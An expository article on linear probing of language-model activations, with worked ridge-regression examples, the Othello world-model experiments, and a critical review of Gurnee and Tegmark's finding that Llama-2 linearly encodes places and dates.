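# Linear representations of truth, space and time in large language models, and whether small models learn local features first

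## What it means for a model to represent something linearly

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or part of a word, that might come next. In its basic training, it makes this prediction repeatedly on enormous quantities of writing, and small adjustments to its numbers each time make the actual continuation more probable. Nobody gives the network a map, a calendar or a list of true statements. Even so, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, computed the positions of places and the dates of events as weighted sums of numbers inside Meta's Llama-2 models. In the same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false statements separate along a direction inside Llama-2 models.

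These results bear on a dispute over whether such networks hold organized information about the world or only a large stock of correlations between words. They also raise the question of whether small models may hold mostly local features, which depend on one token or a few neighboring words, while abstract features such as truth appear only in larger models. Answering either question clearly requires defining "represent", because researchers have used the word for claims of different strength.

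### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The usual design, the transformer, then sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text (this is how something about "Fenway" can reach the token "Park"), and a small feedforward network, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so for a position with vector x the layer computes

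x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added to it. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

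Here, an activation is the vector at one token after one layer. To study what activations contain, an experimenter runs n texts, such as place names, through the model and keeps one activation from each, usually the one at the last token. If each activation has d numbers, the result is a table A with n rows and d columns, and each layer has its own table. In the Llama-2 models, d ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. The experimenter also records the fact of interest for each text, such as the place's latitude, in a column Y that the model never receives.

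### Linear probes and how to score them

A linear probe is a linear function that predicts Y from A. For a continuous quantity the common choice is ridge regression, which looks for the weights W that make ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² as small as possible. The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets how heavily. There is an exact solution:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The example below can be worked by hand because each activation has only two numbers. It lists the activations and publication years of four invented novels. The years average 1900, so Y holds their differences from 1900, which are 30, 10, −14 and −26.

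| Novel | Activation | True year | Predicted, λ = 0 | Predicted, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1930 | 1928 | 1922.4 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1910 | 1912 | 1909.6 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 1886 | 1888 | 1890.4 |
| D | (−1, −1) | 1874 | 1872 | 1877.6 |

Here AᵀA is 4 times the identity matrix and AᵀY is (80, 32). Without a penalty the weights are (80/4, 32/4) = (20, 8), and with λ = 1 they are (80/5, 32/5) = (16, 6.4). Both weight vectors point along (5, 2). Reading the year off along this direction means that the predicted year rises when an activation moves in that direction and does not change when the activation moves at right angles to it, along (−2, 5).

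R² measures the fit. It is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. Without the penalty, R² is 1 − 16/1872, or about 0.99. With λ = 1 it drops to 0.95, because the predictions shrink toward 1900. The Spearman rank correlation depends only on order, and it is 1 in both cases because the four novels stay in the correct order. So when the two measures differ, the probe may have the order right but the scale wrong.

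Experimenters test a probe on data held back from training, because a probe with 8,192 weights and no penalty can fit 8,192 random labels perfectly if the activations are linearly independent. For example, suppose a fifth novel, not used in training, has activation (0.5, −1.5). The penalized probe predicts 1900 + 8 − 9.6 = 1898.4, which experimenters compare with the novel's real date. R² on held-out data can fall below zero, which happens when the probe does worse than a constant guess at the mean.

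For yes/no targets, logistic regression replaces ridge regression. It computes the weighted sum z = w·x + b and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 using the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Researchers can measure the probe's accuracy or its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, while an AUROC of 0 means the probe separates true from false statements perfectly but gives the false ones higher scores.

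Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most, in descending order, and computing them requires no labels. If true and false statements separate along the first one or two components, that separation can't result from fitting a probe to the labels. A probe restricted to the top few dozen components also has far fewer weights for memorizing labels than a probe on the full activations.

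### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than the transformer. Word vectors, the predecessors of a language model's input embeddings, represent each word as a fixed list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) described how the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands closest to "queen". In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands closest to "Paris". If such sums hold in general, the difference between a male word and its female counterpart is roughly the same for every pair, and a single direction represents it.

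Word-vector analogies hold less generally than the examples suggest. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that the GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. The survey traces the current popularity of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 2022 formulation, which holds that neural networks "represent input features as directions in activation space", and distinguishes two readings of it. The strong reading, that all features are directions, already has counterexamples, such as the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week. Hardly any finding could refute the weak reading, that some features are directions, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that the claim is testable only when it specifies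 a model, a layer, a feature and a set of texts. This seems right, so a latitude direction in the middle layers of Llama-2 is no evidence for a truth direction in another model.

A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition, so a model with 4,096 numbers per activation isn't necessarily limited to 4,096 features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how this can happen in a toy network that compresses a list of features x through a narrower layer and is trained to reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. When most features are zero most of the time, the network can learn to represent more features than the layer has dimensions, and their directions may form a regular polygon. With five features in two dimensions, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about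 0.31 of its strength to each neighbor. A negative bias b can remove this interference, and two neighbors are seldom active together.

When feature directions are not at right angles, the direction along which a probe should read a feature differs from the direction along which the model writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes this point with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with 2 units of cat and 3 of happy then has the activation (3.8, 2.4). To recover the 2, the probe needs the weights (1, −0.75), which cancel the happy part exactly but point in a different direction from (1, 0).

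### Decodable, represented, used

Three claims are easy to confuse. A quantity is linearly decodable if a linear probe recovers it on held-out data. It is linearly represented if the model encodes it along a direction or a small set of directions. The model uses this encoding if its later computation depends on it. Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it, but they call a feature linearly represented once a probe's error is low enough, which is linear decodability as defined here.

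A linear probe could decode latitude even from a model that has no direction for latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the possibility that a model has only a direction for each country, indicating whether a place is in it. A probe could then weight each country's direction by that country's latitude, placing every city at the center of its country. The probe would predict latitude with a high R², but the geography would come entirely from its training labels. Success on a harder test of generalization, such as correct predictions for a country absent from the probe's training data, would be evidence against this. A random split of names into training and test sets does not help, because both sets contain cities from the same countries.

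A different worry is that the probe has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. They then trained the same kinds of probes on a control task that assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random. Grammatical information can't help with this task, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a nonlinear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. The MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate on real parts of speech, and its lower selectivity makes that accuracy much weaker evidence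 about ELMo. This is the main argument for keeping probes linear, although the 71.2% score on random labels shows that linear probes memorize too.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the control partly assumes its own conclusion, because a random label per word is still a function of the word's identity, which the representation does encode. This is a strong objection, and it suggests that a control should match the specific shortcut under suspicion. Recent work has moved toward such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which intermediate states in a model's written reasoning would lead to a right answer. Because the probes might only have been detecting how far along the reasoning a state came, the paper compared them with controls whose labels were shuffled among states at the same position. The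 real probes had a higher AUROC than these controls, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

The kind of memorization that Hewitt and Liang measured is less of a concern when the place names are distinct. Their test sentences shared many words with the training sentences, so a probe could reuse labels it had memorized. A random latitude memorized for Lisbon does not help a probe predict the one assigned to Oslo. Testing on held-out names therefore reveals when a probe has only memorized, but it does not rule out that the probe derives latitude from country membership.

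Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may not use the information the probe found. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave some encoders only examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a similar encoder trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63% in both cases, which was still above chance. In another experiment, encoders compared strings of the letters a and b after the researchers had inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could still tell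 whether a string contained c.

The same reasoning applies to Llama-2, but the percentages do not, because these encoders were small and older than the transformers discussed here, and the probe was an MLP. Ravichander and colleagues also found that encoders with fewer hidden units held less of this irrelevant information but did the task equally well. A probe that fails on a small model may therefore show only that the model lacked the capacity to hold information its task did not require.

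To show that the model uses the direction, an experimenter has to change the activation along it during a run and check whether the output changes to match the new value of the quantity.

### A model that plays Othello

The board game Othello provides the clearest case in which all three claims have support. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of squares such as "D3, E3", and the model's vocabulary was the 60 squares on which a player can move. The model was not given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.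 Memorization cannot account for this, because a version trained without any games beginning with C5, one of the four possible openings, still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the activations by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, only somewhat better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the untrained network. The model therefore seemed to represent the board nonlinearly. But a nonlinear probe can do a good deal of computation itself, so the probe may have computed the board rather than the model.

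An intervention partly answered the suspicion. The experimenters picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a disc of the other color, and let the model continue. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it ranked too high and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edit also worked on boards that no legal game can reach, which a table of memorized positions would not include. On those boards, the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

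A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear representation in the same model by changing only the probe's labels. The new labels marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

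If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 or −1 stands for black's or white's turn, then whether a disc is black is the product of the two numbers. No weighted sum of two numbers gives their product, so a linear probe can't recover the disc's colour from them. The model didn't need the product, because the rules are the same for both sides. When a linear probe fails and a model seems to lack some abstract feature, the experimenter may therefore have chosen the wrong labels.

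With a linear direction, the intervention is just one addition at each layer, x′ = x + αp, where p is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at that square and α sets the size of the push. When Nanda and colleagues flipped discs this way, they got 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without intervention and slightly better than the more complex nonlinear edit. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Editing too few layers did not work, possibly because information written by earlier layers was still available.

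Part of the 99% score is easy to get, because many discs never flip and someone who ignored flipping could still guess much of the board from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used that guess as a baseline and found that the linear mine/yours probe closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. So the activations do hold the results of flipping, which the model has to compute. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear probe succeeds even on an Othello model with only one layer.

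Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model increasingly predicted legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be decoded. This suggests that the model also has shortcuts that bypass the complete board. Their edits still worked in these late positions (0.11 errors against 1.99), so the model was still using the board direction, along with any shortcuts.

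This clarity comes largely from Othello's rules, which fix the state of all 64 squares at every move and determine exactly which predictions should change when one disc changes color. In ordinary text, if an experimenter changes the activation for "Lisbon" to represent a point ten degrees farther north, no comparable rules determine which sentences should become more likely. The third claim is therefore harder to test in a language model than the first.

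## Space and time in Llama-2: the Gurnee and Tegmark experiment

Places and dates suit a probing study because anyone can look up the correct value. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark collected about 187,000 names of places, people, artworks and news events, ran them through Llama-2, and fitted linear probes that predicted each one's location or date. Meta had released Llama-2 earlier in 2023 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had made the parameters public, so outside researchers could read the activations. Most of the results below come from Llama-2-70B. The two smaller versions scored lower on every list of names.

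### Six lists of names

Three of the lists contain places, and the other three contain people, works and headlines with a date.

| List | Names | Example | Quantity to predict | R², Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Lake of the Ozarks | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
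| Historical figures | 37,539 | Cleopatra | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody | Release date | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj | Publication date | 0.746 |

The places in the world dataset come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped every place whose English article had fewer than 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, because a model has probably learned little about places that hardly anyone looks up. As a result, the list leans toward the English-speaking world, and it includes many more railway stations from the United Kingdom than from any other country. The US list adds colleges, counties, cities and zip codes. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, and the list includes the 350 most famous from each decade. The headlines come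 from the news desks of the *New York Times*.

A place's name can reveal its location, so Gurnee and Tegmark took some precautions. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They rewrote these as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not take its activation from the token "Iowa", although attention can still carry information from that token to the last one. Many songs and books have generic titles, so they added the creator's name, as in "Stephen King's It". They then put all of a creator's works in either the training data or the test data, because a probe could otherwise have dated one Queen song from another. They also kept New York locations together if they belonged to the same complex, such as a university.

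### Probes at every layer

Gurnee and Tegmark kept the activation at the last token of each name, because only that position can contain information from the whole name. They fitted a separate ridge probe at every layer and scored it on names held back from training. R² rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then leveled off.

Gurnee and Tegmark began with the output of the first layer, so they did not measure how much information the input embeddings already contained. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did so by rerunning the analysis on Llama-2-7B with the original lists and split. Before any attention, the vector for the last token gave an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. At layer 24 of 32, both were 0.88. The last token of a name is often just a fragment of its last word, which could explain part of this gain. But averaging the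 input embeddings of all the tokens in a name gave only 0.53 and 0.60, so most of the improvement comes from what the layers compute.

The R² values in the table come from a layer about 60% of the way through the model. Predictions can have a high R² and still be far off. In Barenholtz's rerun, Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.78 on historical figures but a median error of 95 years, which is longer than most lives, though small against a range of nearly 2,800 years. On places, with an R² of about 0.9, half of the predictions fell within about 760 kilometers of the true location. R² measures errors against the spread of the data, so an error of ten kilometers hardly affects the score for the world but greatly lowers it for a single city. This is one reason New York scored so low, and another is that many of the New York locations are obscure.

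A nonlinear probe did hardly any better than the linear one. Its R² was 0.926 for the world, compared with 0.911 for the linear probe, and it did worse on New York (0.312 against 0.359). In Othello, a large gap between the two kinds of probe was a sign that the experimenters had chosen the wrong labels. The gap here is small, so latitude, longitude and year seem to be reasonable labels for what the activations contain.

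The spelling of a name accounts for some of the score. *How High Is 0.6?* fitted predictors to the names alone, using counts of two- to four-character sequences, and reached an R² of 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places. Spelling often reveals a name's language, which suggests a region. The Llama-2 probes score well above both baselines. For New York, though, spelling reached 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37), and the 70B probe's 0.359 is within that interval. The names contain boroughs and numbers, and a numbered Manhattan street indicates its rough latitude. The New York result is therefore no evidence that Llama-2 has a map of the city, and Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that the model represents space at several scales has to rest on the world and US results.

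The basic finding also holds in Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model from Alibaba. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recovered the coordinates of held-out cities from that model with an R² of 0.62 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude. These scores are not directly comparable with Llama-2's because the cities come from a different list.

### What the prompt changes

Gurnee and Tegmark compared bare names with names inside various prompts to check whether a probe succeeds only when the text contains a question about the place or date. If so, the activation could contain an answer the model is about to give rather than something it retrieves whenever the name appears. Some prompts included a question about the latitude and longitude, or the release date. Others included a hint, such as that the place was in the United States. Neither made much difference, which suggests that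 the model automatically retrieves a rough location or date from the name alone.

Writing the name in capitals lowered the probes' scores somewhat, probably because capitals break a familiar name into unfamiliar tokens that the early layers then have to reassemble. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more, and by more than Gurnee and Tegmark had expected. The evidence supports their claim that the representations are robust to prompting, but only for prompts that make sense. For headlines, the probes did better when Gurnee and Tegmark added a period and took the activation there, which suggests that the model gathers information about a sentence at the punctuation that ends it.

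### A model that stores only countries

None of these results rules out Gurnee and Tegmark's own objection, that the model may store only which country each place is in. Suppose it has only three features, "in Sweden", "in Italy" and "in Kenya", with directions at right angles. Every Swedish place then has the activation (1, 0, 0), every Italian place (0, 1, 0) and every Kenyan place (0, 0, 1). From its training labels, the probe can learn the weights (62, 43, 1), which are roughly the latitudes of the three countries' centers.

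| City | True latitude | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Kiruna, Sweden | 68 | 62 |
| Malmö, Sweden | 56 | 62 |
| Milan, Italy | 45 | 43 |
| Palermo, Italy | 38 | 43 |
| Lodwar, Kenya | 3 | 1 |
| Mombasa, Kenya | −4 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 130 and the squared deviations from the mean to about 4,181, so R² is 1 − 130/4181, or 0.97. This is higher than any R² in the Llama-2 study, even though the model here contains no geography. The weakness shows only between cities in the same country, such as Milan and Palermo, for which the probe predicts the same latitude.

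The weakness also appears if the training data contain no Italian places. The ridge penalty then keeps the probe's weight on "in Italy" at zero, because that weight wouldn't reduce the training error. If the probe also has a constant term and the penalty is very small, it fits Sweden as 31.5 + 30.5 and Kenya as 31.5 − 30.5, and predicts 31.5 for every Italian city. It would predict the same for every city in Iceland or Argentina if those countries had features of their own. If the model had a genuine latitude direction, the weights learned from Sweden and Kenya would apply to Italy as well.

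### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on Llama-2 by removing one country at a time from the probe's training data, then testing the probe on that country. For the other lists, they removed a US state, a New York borough, a century of historical figures, a decade of artworks or a year of headlines.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the predictions using proximity error, because an error of 500 kilometers matters more on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. A place's proximity error is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. With 1,000 places in the test, an error of 0.071 means that about 71 other predictions were closer. A perfect prediction scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5.

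For Llama-2-70B, the error on world places was 0.071 when the training data included other places from the same country and 0.164 when it did not. For historical figures, leaving others from the same century out of the training data made almost no difference to the error (0.115 and 0.119). Maps of the predictions help explain the world result, because they show that the probe put a missing country in roughly the right position relative to other countries, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model has its own spatial arrangement and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into degrees.

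Separate country features at right angles cannot produce this result, because they would give every missing country the same prediction. But the result doesn't rule out a weaker version of the objection, which Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged. The model may have a hierarchy of yes/no features, some of which cover places in more than one country. In the example, an "in Europe" feature would be active for both Swedish and Italian places. Without Italy in the training data, the probe with the smallest weights would then have a constant of 21⅓, add 20⅓ for Europe and another 20⅓ for Sweden, and subtract 20⅓ for Kenya. It would still predict 62 for Sweden and 1 for Kenya, but its prediction for Italy would be 21⅓ + 20⅓ = 41⅔, little more than one degree from the country's center at 43.

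The prediction is that close by luck, since it depends on where Sweden and Kenya happen to be, but the northward shift comes from the feature Italy shares with Sweden. Features such as "Spanish-speaking" or "Mediterranean" could likewise put many missing countries in roughly the right relative position without any direction for latitude or longitude.

The same reasoning applies to centuries. If each century had its own unrelated feature, leaving one out would have made the probe much less accurate, so the small change from 0.115 to 0.119 is good evidence that neighboring centuries have similar activations. A missing century usually has a neighbor on each side, and people of the fifteenth century share institutions, titles and wars with people of the fourteenth and the sixteenth. This similarity would be enough for the probe to place the missing century between them, so the result does not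 show that the model has a fine-grained timeline.

### How much of the score is country membership

The holdout test shows that Llama-2 has more than separate country features, but not how much of the probe's R² those features account for. Barenholtz measured this on Llama-2-7B. Predicting each place's coordinates as the average for its true country gave an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for the probe. Country membership alone could therefore account for a higher score than the probe's. Barenholtz also replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all the probe's information about position within countries, yet R² rose to 0.93 and 0.94.

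Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. These correlations are positive but too weak to locate places accurately within a country. For historical figures, the corresponding predictor, which used only the century of death, had an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Within centuries, the correlation between predicted and true years of death was 0.12.

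Another result from the same rerun goes against the country-only hypothesis. Barenholtz subtracted from the activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country. R² then dropped to 0.01 or less, which confirms that country membership accounted for nearly all of the score. But a new probe trained on what remained ordered places within their countries better than the original probe, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Presumably the original probe's weights mainly fit the large differences between countries. If the activations encoded only the country, as in the example with Sweden, Italy and Kenya, nothing would remain after the subtraction, and no probe could tell Milan from Palermo. So Llama-2-7B has some information about position within countries, even though it contributes very little to the R² for the world.

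A feature for the country is the same for every US place, so it cannot help a probe tell them apart. With an R² of 0.864 and a spelling baseline of 0.46, the US places are therefore arguably stronger evidence for a spatial arrangement than the world places are. A probe could still rely on features for individual states, as it could rely on country features for the world list. None of these studies includes an equivalent of the country-average comparison for the US list, and Barenholtz did not analyze that list.

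Barenholtz also ran a harsher holdout test that removed whole continents. Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. For the Americas, the median error in longitude was 152.5 degrees, about the difference between Chicago and Samarkand. Removing whole periods from the historical figures left an R² of 0.19.

This test is somewhat unfair to the model. Without the Americas, the training data contain very few places far to the west, so the probe has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark had already found that absolute positions are lost even when a single country is held out. They claimed only that relative positions survive, which the R² for held-out continents does not measure. The result does show that a longitude probe cannot simply be extended to new parts of the world. Fixed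 word vectors, which involve no transformer, reached an R² of roughly 0.5 on the same places, and Barenholtz concludes that accuracy on held-out names is not enough to distinguish a map from associations between words.

### Entity types and principal components

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2 encodes features like latitude the same way for different types of entity, such as cities and lakes. They trained probes with one type left out, then tested them on that type. The probes mostly transferred, so a probe trained without lakes could still place lakes. The exception was the artworks dataset, where a probe trained on some kinds of work did badly on another. One possible explanation is that songs, films and books are distributed differently over the years, so the probe learns an average date that is wrong for the missing type.

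The transfer rules out a separate encoding for each type of place. But it does not address the country-membership objection, because an Italian lake and an Italian city would both activate an "in Italy" feature.

A probe with 8,192 weights for each coordinate could memorize its training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the largest principal components of the activations. As they added components, the Spearman rank correlation rose much faster than R². A few components were therefore enough to put places and dates in roughly the right order, but predicting the actual degrees and years required more weights. They interpreted this, like the holdout results, as a sign that the model has its own arrangement of places and dates, which the probe needs the extra weights to convert into human units. Barenholtz later found that 300 components of Llama-2-7B's activations gave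 an R² of 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, compared with 0.88 from all 4,096 dimensions.

So the probes do not succeed because they have too many weights. But the largest principal components probably also encode country membership. When Barenholtz removed everything that the country predicted, the activations for places lost between a fifth and a quarter of their variance. Features for countries and continents would therefore appear among the first components and put places in a rough order, whether or not the model also had a direction for latitude.

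### Space neurons and time neurons

These tests measure only what a probe can recover. Gurnee and Tegmark said that none of them shows the model uses the information, and they looked for evidence of use in individual neurons.

Each neuron in the model's MLPs has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. Roughly, it computes the dot product of its input weights with the residual stream, turns the result into another number, and adds its output weights, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. The dot product has the same form as a linear probe, but its weights come from training on next-token prediction instead of on labels. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. When they projected the activations onto those weights, the results correlated with true locations or dates across all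 entity types. For neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, for example, the correlation with the release dates of artworks was 0.77.

The experimenters used the trained probes to choose these neurons from the more than 350,000 in Llama-2-7B, so the selection depended partly on labels. Even so, a correlation of 0.77 over thousands of works is far too high to be due to chance. But the neuron may respond to something else that changes steadily with time, such as the vocabulary of pop music, which would also correlate with release dates.

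To test whether neuron 3610 affects what the model writes, Gurnee and Tegmark prompted the model with a famous song, film or book and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would have to indicate the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token, repeated this over a range of values, and did the same with nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. For all three works, changing neuron 3610 alone changed the decade the model predicted.

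This is the study's most direct evidence of use, but it is narrow because it involves only one neuron and three works, in a prompt that already supplies the century. The study did not include a corresponding test on a space neuron.

Gurnee and Tegmark set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles on places and on contemporary art and entertainment. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts in which the model's next-token loss rose the most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so with natural logarithms an increase of 2.1 means the probability fell to about an eighth of its previous value.

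One of the space neurons had an increase of that size in an article on a place called Bom Jesus, where the next token was "Aw", the Köppen code for a tropical savanna climate. The rest of that neuron's list was also about climate, such as temperatures and the months in which dry seasons end. The other space neuron had its largest increase on the token "Europe", in a phrase about Mount Etna being one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The probability of that token fell to about a seventh. The lists for the time neurons contain many sentences about when a single came out, but in most of these the next token was the beginning of a title, not a date. Without neuron 3610, the model also did worse at completing the years of the *Carry On* films, "1958–19", with a 7.

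These lists show that the neurons help the model predict words that depend on place and period. By design, the lists contain only the most extreme cases, so they do not show how much the model relies on the neurons elsewhere. They are also consistent with the rival hypothesis, because a neuron that helps predict tropical climate codes would correlate strongly with latitude, and one that helps predict "Europe" is close to being the "in Europe" feature from the example above. Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned spatial and temporal features and uses them. That conclusion is fair if "spatial features" includes regions and climates, but it is less convincing for latitude and longitude themselves.

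### Whether this is a map

The study attracted a great deal of attention, partly because Gurnee and Tegmark described their findings as the basic ingredients of a world model. In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not dispute the results but denied that they showed a model of anything. He argued that what people write about cities correlates with where the cities are, as researchers had known for years from simpler methods, and that such a correlation is no substitute for a map. He also pointed out that the study's own world map places many North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus had consulted, added that a line from −180 to 180 degrees does not account for longitude being circular.

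The cities that the probe places in the Atlantic are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the model. A linear probe with imperfect information reduces its squared error by pulling predictions toward the average, as the penalized probe did with the four novels. The average longitude of a worldwide list of places is well east of America, so when the probe has little information about an American city, it will tend to place the city too far east, in the ocean.

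*There is a globe in your LLM*, an informal post, used the same world places as the 2023 study but trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict positions on a sphere. A place at latitude φ and longitude θ has the coordinates (cos φ cos θ, cos φ sin θ, sin φ), so places just across the 180-degree line from each other are neighbors. On held-out places, the average error was 535 miles, measured straight through the Earth. Longitude therefore formed a straight line in the 2023 study because of the labels the experimenters had chosen. But the post left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model had named the wrong country for them. This lowers the error and keeps the places where a set of country features would work best.

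Neither reply addresses what Davis saw as the real issue, whether the model uses these positions for anything. Davis proposed taking a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and asking the model how far it is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the model worked from the probe's map, its answer should be wrong in the same way, and Davis was willing to bet at long odds that it would not be. The test is flawed because the error may come from the probe rather than the model. Intervening on the city's activation, as in the experiments on Othello discs, would avoid this problem.

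The 2023 study contains no experiment of this kind for places. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured, but did not claim to show, that the representations belong to a larger causal world model that the language model uses for inference and prediction. They also left the shape of the representations open, though they suspected it was closer to a mesh of reference points than to two straight axes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later used their artworks and US places datasets to fit curved representations in Llama-2-7B.

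## Whether places and dates lie on straight lines or curves, and whether models use them

A linear probe can read a quantity off a curve almost as well as off a straight line, so accurate probes for latitude and year don't show which of the two the activations follow. Experimenters need to know this to test whether a model uses its representations of places and dates, because changing a place or date inside the model requires moving the activations along the right path.

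### Reading a curve with a linear probe

Suppose a model arranges years around a half circle, with 1900 at 0 degrees, 1930 at 30, 1960 at 60 and 1990 at 90. Each year's activation consists of two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle. The first coordinates of the four years are 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0. Their order is right, but their spacing is wrong, because 1900 and 1930 are 0.13 apart while 1960 and 1990 are 0.5 apart. The table gives the predictions of the best linear probe on the first coordinate alone and of the best one on both coordinates.

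| True year | First coordinate | Predicted from the first coordinate | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1 | 1910.7 | 1900.5 |
| 1930 | 0.87 | 1921.9 | 1928.7 |
| 1960 | 0.5 | 1952.7 | 1961.3 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1994.7 | 1989.5 |

With one coordinate, the probe's rank correlation is 1 and its R² is 0.94. With both, R² rises to 0.999 and the largest error is 1.3 years, although the years still lie on a curve. A nonlinear probe could improve on this only slightly. So the finding that nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones on Llama-2 shows that places and dates are linearly decodable, but it is little evidence of whether they lie on straight lines or curves.

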